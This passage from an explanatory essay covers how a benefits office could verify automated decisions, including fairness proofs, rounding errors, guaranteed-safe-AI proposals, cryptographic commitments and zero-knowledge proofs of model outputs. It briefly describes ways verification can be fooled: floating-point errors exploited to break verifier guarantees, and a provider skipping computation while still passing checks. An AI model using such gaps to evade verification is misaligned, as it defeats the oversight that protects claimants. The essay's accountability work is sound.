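These percentages are shares of input combinations, not of people. A network could be fair in 95 percent of combinations and still treat most real applicants unfairly, if their inputs fall in the other 5 percent. The office does not need a proof for last year's claimants, because it can run a paired test on all 20,000 claims, but the proof is useful for people who have not applied yet.

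A developer can also aim for fairness from the start. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) describes a method that begins with a network Fairify has certified and trains it in a way that provably keeps it fair.

### Proxies for a protected attribute

A much easier way for a supplier to prove that sex alone never changes a decision is to leave sex out of the model's inputs, which makes the claim trivially true. Amsterdam's first welfare model was biased, but it would have passed the same test for nationality because nationality was not an input.

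Other inputs can still act as proxies for the missing attribute. Working hours may partly reveal someone's sex, and an address may partly reveal their ethnicity. An expert could ask for a stronger proof that changing sex and working hours together doesn't affect the result. But nearly every useful input is related to some protected attribute, and if the proof has to cover changes to all these inputs, only a model that gives everyone the same result can pass.

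She could instead try to prove that two groups have similar false positive rates. This property covers proxies, even ones she hasn't identified, but it depends on how common each kind of person is. She therefore has to include an assumed population in the specification, and the proof no longer applies if the real population differs or changes. She also has to know which claims are correct, which she can't determine from the network. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes verifiers that give explicit error bounds for group measures, but notes that formal methods for fairness typically face size limits.

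If the office does not record ethnicity, it may be tempted to guess people's ethnicity from their addresses. For example, it might label everyone in the north of the city "group A" and everyone in the south "group B".

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| People in group A | 60, none flagged | 40, none flagged |
| People in group B | 40, of whom 20 flagged | 60, of whom 20 flagged |
| Flagged overall | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

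Under the office's labels, the model flags 20 percent of each group. It actually flags 40 percent of group B and nobody in group A. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves in general that fairness towards guessed groups does not guarantee fairness towards the real ones, even with the best possible guess. A certificate based on guessed groups should at least include how often the guesses are wrong.

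### Rounding errors

Many verifiers treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. Suppose the benefits office lowered the cut-off for its own formula to 0.3. A claimant with one house move and two missed appointments scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, which is not above the cut-off. But most programs store these numbers in binary, where neither 0.1 nor 0.2 has an exact form, so the sum comes out as 0.30000000000000004. The computer flags her, although a proof that assumes exact numbers would show that it cannot.

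A large network adds up millions of rounded numbers, and the rounding errors can invalidate a proof about it. Katz and colleagues monitored these errors in Reluplex and corrected them when they grew too large, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used such errors to find inputs that violated the robustness guarantees of a complete verifier, and to build networks that led an incomplete verifier to wrong results.

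Rounding is still a problem. The same network can give slightly different outputs on another machine or with other software, because the order of additions affects rounding. In earlier competitions the judges accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property and another refute it, and in principle both would be right. In 2026 the judges required the inputs of a counterexample to meet the specification exactly, and ran every network in one fixed software environment. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases can still depend on numerical details. Researchers are also developing methods that take rounding into account, as in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026).

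The practical remedy is to prove that the score stays below the cut-off by a margin larger than any possible rounding error. The claimant with a debt of 0.6 scores 0.9 against a cut-off of 1.0, and a network with two units cannot produce a rounding error as large as 0.1. For a larger network, the expert should first calculate how large the rounding error can be.

### Wrong records

A proof about a model, like a proof about written rules, assumes that the facts are right. Suppose the claimant's true debt is 0.6, but a creditor reported 0.7. Her score then rises from 0.9 to 1.1, and the office flags her.

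Robustness proofs can help here if the office uses them to find fragile decisions. At a recorded debt of 0.7, an error of 0.05 is enough to explain the flag, because anyone with a true debt of 0.65 or less stays at or below 1.0. The office could calculate this distance for every flagged claim and tell the claimant, who would then know which document to look for. An investigator could also check the weakest cases first. The office has to decide how large an error is realistic, which depends on how creditors report debts, not on the network.

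### Language models

The main difficulty in proving facts about a chatbot that answers claimants' questions is deciding what to prove. The office might want the chatbot never to mislead anyone, but "misleading" has no mathematical definition. The office could prove that the chatbot never produces any sentence on a short list, but the chatbot could still express the same falsehood in other words.

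The sentence classifiers in the 2026 competition show how far current methods are from the problem. They are two small networks that each sort sentences into two classes, one trained on questions about whether the user is talking to a robot and the other on medical questions. To produce a specification, researchers took a sentence, generated rewordings that preserve its meaning, and used a language model to turn each version into a list of 30 numbers, which can be treated as a point. They drew the smallest box containing these points, and the verifiers' task was to prove that the classifier puts every point in the box into the correct class. This was true for 418 of the 1,080 boxes, and each of the other 662 contained a misclassified point.

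Both results are hard to interpret. A counterexample may be harmless, because a point inside the box may not correspond to any sentence a person could write. A proof may not cover real rewordings that the researchers did not think of, because these may lie outside the box. The language model that turns sentences into numbers is also unverified, and these networks only sort sentences rather than write them as a chatbot does.

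Verifying the software around the chatbot is more realistic. An ordinary program could calculate the claimant's entitlement and insert the figure into the reply, so the chatbot could not invent the amount. An expert could prove that this program follows the law. The chatbot could still advise someone entitled to €200 a month not to bother applying, so the office would have to test for that.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

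Some researchers want to rely much more on proofs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), whose authors include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes three components for any sufficiently dangerous AI system. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of harm, that others can check.

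The paper argues that society already holds critical infrastructure to high safety standards, and that AI systems may soon be at least as critical. Above some level of risk, developers should therefore have to show that their systems are safe, instead of leaving others to show that they are dangerous. The paper also argues that safety guarantees could be feasible without making AI systems uncompetitive.

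The world model is the most controversial component. Suppose the benefits office had to guarantee that no more than ten eligible people a year lose their payments because of its score. Proving facts about the network would be easier than building the world model, which would have to describe how often the registers are wrong, how investigators treat people who miss a letter, and how many claimants give up instead of objecting. These are all estimates, and the proof would be no more certain than they are.

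Andrew Dickson made this objection in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, arguing that proofs are about symbols, while the harms people fear most happen in the physical world. Proving that an AI system cannot help create a dangerous virus would require a far more exact model of human biology than any that exists, along with precise data about its starting conditions. Even then, people could trust the guarantee only if inspectors kept confirming that the real machine matched the one in the proof.

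Supporters can reply that engineers also rely on simplified models of bridges and aircraft, and that they can design a model to overestimate danger as a precaution. This reply is convincing where people understand the system's surroundings well. For example, the geometry of two aircraft approaching each other is known, so proofs about their collision warnings are clearly worth having. The reply is much less convincing for a general-purpose assistant that talks to millions of people about any subject.

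AI has weakened one traditional objection to proofs, that they take too much labour, as the verification of xv6 showed. It may also help with world models, but people would still have to judge whether a model leaves out something important, because a proof checker cannot. Even without AI's help, a city could put the burden of proof on the supplier by refusing to buy a system unless the supplier proves the few properties that are provable and produces test results for the rest.

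### Proofs that use an explanation of the model

General verifiers don't use information about what a network has learned, so they have to check an enormous number of cases. Interpretability, the study of how networks work inside, could reduce that number. If researchers know which method a network uses, they can prove that the method works and that the network follows it closely enough.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues proved minimum accuracies for 151 small transformers that had learned to pick the largest number from a short list. With 64 possible numbers and lists of four, there are almost 17 million lists to check. But these networks work by paying most attention to the largest number and copying it, so much of the proof can compare numbers two at a time, and there are only 4,096 ordered pairs. The researchers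 wrote 102 proof strategies, each guaranteeing a minimum accuracy. Shorter proofs needed a better understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave stronger guarantees.

The approach also strictly tests explanations. If researchers have misunderstood a network, the minimum accuracy they can prove will probably be too low to be useful. In 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues applied this test to networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Using their explanation, they could prove that 45 percent of the networks were at least 95 percent accurate, while earlier explanations of the same kind of network gave no useful guarantee.

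The main obstacle is that the explanation leaves out small irregularities, which occur in every part of a network and follow no visible pattern. A proof has to assume that they all do as much damage as possible at the same time. The two-unit network got its impossible score of 1.1 for the same reason, because the interval bounds combined two maximums that could never occur together. In that case, writing out the terms showed that they cancelled. Without a pattern, the irregularities can't be cancelled this way, and over many layers their assumed effects can add up until the guaranteed accuracy is no better than guessing. No such proof seems to exist yet for a language model of the size that companies use in their products.

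## Showing that the disclosed system is the one that decided

A proof about a network holds only for the version that the expert checked, and documentation, published code and test results are also limited to the version they cover. If Spain's ministry hands over BOSCO's code, Civio will still have to find out whether it is the version that refused the widows. Elon Musk addressed the same problem when he promised to let outsiders compare X's published code with the running system.

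The system in use can differ from the disclosed one even when no one intends to deceive. In many parts of the United States, officials are allowed to use only certified voting software, but they have often installed newer, uncertified versions to fix bugs or add functions, as Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) note in *Accountable Algorithms*.

### Why disclosure does not settle it

Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that an authority decides fairly. Someone who faces a tax audit could read the whole program and still not know whether it or an official chose her. Ordinary logs don't settle this, because anyone who controls the computer can rewrite them. Random selection is even harder to check, because a program that draws names at random gives a different result every time. Nobody can repeat the draw, and a dishonest official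 could run it repeatedly and keep the result he likes best.

They also consider full disclosure undesirable in many cases. Tax evaders could learn what triggers an audit and avoid it, and a lender could lose its trade secrets. Privacy is a better reason for secrecy, since it applies even to an office with nothing to hide. The office would have to publish the files of all 20,000 claimants to show by disclosure alone that it treated them alike.

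Their alternative is to prove procedural regularity, which means that the authority decided every case by the same rule, fixed in advance. It has four parts:

| Condition | What it rules out in the benefits office |
|---|---|
| The same rule decides every case | An exception for the alderman's brother |
| The office records the rule before it knows whom the rule will affect | A new weight, added in March to catch one particular claimant |
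| The rule and the inputs are enough to reproduce each decision | A flag that nobody can reconstruct afterwards |
| No interested party controls the random choices | "Random" checks that keep selecting people who complained |

### Redesigning the visa lottery

The main example is the American Diversity Visa Lottery, which awarded 50,000 residence visas a year to people from countries that send few immigrants to the United States. The State Department grouped applicants by country of birth and put each group in random order. It then took a set number from the top of each list and checked whether they were eligible. Some applicants suspected that the government picked its favourites. This suspicion could endanger the winners, because people at home might see the visa as a reward for secretly working with the Americans. The State Department also announced incorrect results for the 2012 lottery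 because of programming errors.

Publishing the program would not have removed the suspicion, because the program took its random numbers from the operating system and nobody could repeat the draw. Applicants did not want their names published, and if the department had published anonymous numbers instead, it could have decided afterwards whose number had won.

The redesigned lottery would work like this:

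1. Before anyone applies, the department publishes a cryptographic commitment to its program, a short code that binds it to the program without revealing it. It also publishes a random number of its own.
2. Once it has the applications, it publishes commitments to them, so it can no longer alter them unnoticed.
3. Someone draws another random number at a public ceremony. Kroll points out that lotteries with human operators gain trust in the same way, by drawing balls on television.
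4. The program combines both numbers with a code calculated from each application. The result, called a seed, determines the applicant's place on the list.
5. The department publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed program, applied to the committed applications and the seeds, gives the announced results. The proof reveals nothing else about the applicants.

The fourth step works because one fair source of randomness is enough. Suppose the numbers run from 0 to 99, the department chose 41, and the ceremony produces 77. Adding them and dropping the hundreds gives 18. If the draw is fair and the department had to choose first, all 100 results are equally likely, whatever number the department chose.

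If an applicant disputes the result, a court can order the department to open the commitments and can repeat the calculation. But the department could still enter invented applicants and give their winning places to anyone it liked. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that this is harder to rule out and refer to methods from research on verifiable elections. In one case of insider cheating, an American court convicted a lottery association employee who had installed software on the computer that controlled the draw and used what he learned to buy winning tickets.

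The lottery redesign seems to have remained a proposal, but the benefits office could use the same kind of seed for its random checks of unflagged claims. A claimant told she was chosen by chance could then verify it.

### A regular process can still discriminate

In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, a published reply to Kroll and colleagues, the law professor Pauline Kim (2017) argues that they give too little credit to transparency, which she takes to include auditing a system's results. The causes of bias often lie outside the code. Suppose supervisors rate women too low and a hiring model learns from their ratings. Kroll and colleagues suggest also hiring a random selection of the people the model would have rejected, and updating the model if they do well. Kim answers that the same supervisors would be rating these new hires. Only a comparison of actual outcomes can reveal whether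 a group fares worse.

They also disagree about American law. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded promotion exam results because nearly all the successful candidates were white. Kroll and colleagues feared that this ruling might stop employers from correcting a biased model after an audit. Kim replies that the city had harmed identifiable people who had prepared for that exam, whereas an employer who changes a model for future applicants takes nothing away from anyone. Later lower court rulings support Kim's reading.

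Kim is right about discrimination. If the address register counts group B's moves twice, flawless proofs will still confirm that every wrongful flag came from the disclosed system. But the two positions are easier to combine than the debate suggests. Kroll and colleagues accept that procedural regularity does not make a rule good. Auditors, in turn, need the tamper-proof records they propose, because an office could otherwise pass an audit by choosing which files to hand over.

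### Sealing the rules before the year starts

The benefits office can make a commitment with ordinary software. In December 2025 it puts the eligibility rules, the score's formula and the cut-off into one file and runs the file through a hash function, a standard program that turns any file into a short code called a hash. The common hash function SHA-256 produces a 64-character hash however large the file is. Changing one digit of the cut-off produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash. The office prints the hash in the city's official gazette. Anyone who later receives the file can hash it and compare the result with the printed hash to see whether the office has changed the file.

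A commitment must also hide its contents, which a plain hash may not do. If the office hashed only a claimant's inputs, a neighbour could work them out. With up to 10 house moves and 20 missed appointments, there are only 231 combinations, so a laptop could hash them all instantly and look for a match. The office therefore adds a long random number, called the opening key, to a file before hashing it, and gives the key only to people entitled to see the contents.

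During the year, the office logs every decision when it makes it. The claimant whose September move the register counted twice has this entry:

| Field | Entry 3,342 |
|---|---|
| Date | 2 March 2026 |
| Rules | Version 3.1, with the hash from the gazette |
| Inputs | Moves on 14 May 2024, 1 September 2025 and 8 September 2025; no missed appointments |
| Output | 0.60, flagged |
| Staff action | Sent to an investigator |

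The office hashes each entry, using a separate key for each one. Every evening it combines the day's hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash remains, which it publishes. With 80 claims a day, this takes seven rounds. The claimant can check her entry without seeing anyone else's data. She needs the entry, its key and one other hash from each round. A small program on her adviser's computer uses these to recompute the final hash and compares it with the published one.

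The office could still leave a case out of the log, so it should number the entries and print each entry's number on the matching letter. Someone whose letter has no valid number then knows that something is wrong. The office could also falsely claim to have lost an opening key. Kroll and colleagues suggest that a court could then assume that the missing file would have counted against the office, as American courts may do when someone destroys electronic evidence on purpose. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a more elaborate record-keeping system for cases in which even the rules are secret. It combines commitments with zero-knowledge proofs so that a government cannot back-date a record and must account for deleting one.

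### Checking one case

If the office discloses the formula, the adviser can recalculate the score. Three moves at 0.2 each make 0.60, which is above 0.5, so the office followed its rule. The claimant's record is still wrong, but the log is useful evidence of the error because the office cannot quietly correct the date and later deny that it had three moves on file.

The same check can reveal a fault that the documentation would not show. Suppose one of the office's computers still runs version 3.0, which has a cut-off of 0.45. A man with two moves and two missed appointments scores 0.50, so this computer flags him, although version 3.1 would not. When his adviser applies the committed rules to the logged inputs, the result does not match the computer's decision.

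If the formula is secret, the claimant can confirm only that her entry exists and that its inputs are right. An auditor could open the committed file in confidence and recalculate a random sample of entries. Even if all 300 entries in a sample were correct, the auditor could rule out only failure rates above about 1 percent.

### From the published file to the running machine

An office could keep a careful log on one computer and make its decisions on another. Source code also normally has to be translated by a program called a compiler into machine code, which people can hardly read, before a computer runs it. Two translations of the same code often differ slightly, for instance because the compiler inserted the time of day. In a reproducible build, programmers remove these differences, so everyone who translates the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file. An auditor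 can then make her own translation and compare its hash with that of the office's file. The weights of a learned model need no translation, so she can hash the weights file directly.

The auditor has still only examined a file the office gave her. Hardware attestation connects the file to a machine. Some chips hash the software they load and sign the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The auditor verifies the signature and compares the hash with her own hash of the file.

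A zero-knowledge proof needs no special chip, because it is about the calculation rather than the machine that runs it. The office commits cryptographically to the rules, a claimant's inputs and her result, then proves that the rules turn those inputs into that result. The claimant can open the commitments to her own inputs and result. The commitment to the rules is the one published in the gazette, so she knows, without seeing the rules, that the office applied the same ones to her as to everyone else.

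Such a proof is possible because a random check can expose a false calculation. The office's software turns the calculation into curves. Suppose the correct curve is the line *y* = 2*x* + 3 and a false one is *y* = 5*x* + 3, which meet only at *x* = 0. If the office has to commit to its line before the checker picks *x* at random from two billion values, a false line has one chance in two billion of giving the right answer. More complicated curves can meet at more points, but these are still very few of the possible points. Checking a few random points is therefore almost as reliable as repeating the whole calculation, and takes much less work. The office also mixes random numbers into the curves so that the points reveal nothing about the formula.

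| Method | What an outsider still has to trust | Where people use it |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments and logs | The hash function; that the office logs every case | Web browsers rely on public logs of website certificates |
| Reproducible builds | The compiler; that the office runs the file | The Debian operating system and the Tor browser |
| Hardware attestation | The chip maker's keys and firmware; that nobody has tampered with the chip | Commercial servers and AI chips |
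| Zero-knowledge proofs | The cryptography; the software that checks the proof | Some cryptocurrencies; for large AI models, only prototypes |

Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation shifts trust to the chip maker's keys and firmware, and to the chip's resistance to attackers who measure it while it runs. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a technology company's blog post, the protection that Nvidia declares for its H100 chip excludes sophisticated physical attacks. The office under suspicion may own the chip and hold the key to the server room, so attestation is more convincing if the machine is in someone else's building.

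There seem to be no public reports of a benefits authority using all these methods together, but the simplest needs no new technology. Rotterdam retrained its model every year, so it could have established which version it was using by publishing one line a year in a gazette.

### What zero-knowledge proofs cost

According to *Jolt Atlas* (2026), proving a calculation with general-purpose methods takes 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as long as running it. This hardly matters for the benefits office's formula, which runs in less than a millionth of a second. Proving it would take less than a second, plus some fixed overhead.

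Specialised methods make proofs practical for much larger models. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that zkPyTorch proves the output of VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, in 2.2 seconds per image. At that speed, proofs for a year's 20,000 claims would take about 12 hours. Models that score people are usually far smaller. Rotterdam's 500 trees contained at most about 4,500 questions, so the model's size would probably not have prevented such proofs, although someone would have had to write the software for that type of model.

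Proving a language model's output takes much more computation because the model repeats billions of operations for every token (a word or part of a word). The compiler behind *ZKTorch* (2025) ran on a server with 4 terabytes of memory. *DiFR* (2025) puts that compiler's proving time for a model with 7 billion parameters at about 2,646 seconds, or 44 minutes, per token.

Other systems are far faster. The figures below for DeepProve come from a review by Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. The figures for zkLLM come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Sable's developer, Solberg (2026), reports its figures in *Sable*.

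| System | Parameters in the model | Proving time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | 270 million | Up to 86 tokens a minute | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds for one run | 2.4 seconds |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 19 seconds |

The systems ran on different machines and prove somewhat different things, so the table is not a ranking. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights, and recommends Sable for auditors of models with public weights. As *zkComposer* (2026) points out, users can also rerun a model themselves if its weights are public. However, they need suitable hardware, and a language model can give slightly different results on another machine.

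In Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), the aim is for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Anthropic's system for this, FlashProve, keeps the model's weights hidden. The largest model whose outputs it has proved so far has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. Solberg reports that FlashProve handles about 111 tokens per second on one H100 chip, but by default each proof checks only one token. Song reports that proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as ordinary processing. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, describes FlashProve as a prototype.

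Sable and FlashProve replace the ordinary model with a version that calculates in whole numbers, because rounding would otherwise make the result ambiguous. Sable's version agrees with the ordinary model on the most likely next token only 86.3 percent of the time. A provider therefore has to give users the whole-number version, or the proof will be about a different model from the one that answered them. Song's design leaves the ordinary model in place and proves randomly chosen parts of its computation. But at the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation and still pass.

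An authority could realistically prove every decision made by a score, a decision tree or a network of up to roughly 100 million parameters. For models with tens of billions of parameters, it makes more sense to prove only disputed answers. Solberg estimates that a proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. A benefits office whose chatbot ran the whole-number version could therefore log each exchange and produce a proof when a claimant complained. Proving every answer of a very large model while the user waits is not yet practical.

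Few vendors sell zero-knowledge proofs of model outputs. *Beyond Training* (September 2026), a review, found that none of the four vendors it examined did. The company Attestable has announced a speed of 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion parameters. According to noze, as of 12 August outsiders could not rerun Attestable's benchmarks, and the company had not said which proof system it used. An office should not buy a proof system if it cannot check the performance claims.

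### Proving that a secret model is fair

Zero-knowledge proofs can also cover claims about a whole model. *FairZK* (2025) describes a system that takes 343 seconds to prove a fairness score for a secret model with 47 million parameters. The owner needs only one such proof per version of the model, so the time is no obstacle.

The method is fast because it calculates fairness from the weights and some summary figures about the people concerned, instead of running the model on a set of cases. The proof therefore does not show how often the model wrongly flagged real members of each group. If the summary figures are wrong or out of date, the model can have a valid fairness certificate and still treat people unfairly. Kroll and colleagues mention a simpler proof that a credit score would have been the same if the applicant's gender were reversed. Like any paired test, it misses discrimination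 through proxies for gender.

### What passes every check

An office can commit itself to a bad rule. If the score is unfair to people in temporary housing, the log will show that it was consistently unfair to them all year. The office might advertise its decisions as "cryptographically verified", which a claimant could easily mistake for "correct".

A proof can also be valid when the inputs are false. The proof for our claimant would be valid even though she moved only twice, so she needs a letter with the dates far more than a proof. Song likewise says that his system does not guarantee that information from outside tools is true.

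Finally, staff can act outside the log. An official who dislikes a claimant can ask a colleague to visit her without running the score. If the visit has no log number, the claimant can at least ask why. Unequal treatment of two flagged claimants with the same score is harder to notice. An investigator can close one case after a glance at the file and search the other claimant's home. The office can require investigators to log their reasons, but the cryptography protects only what they choose to write.
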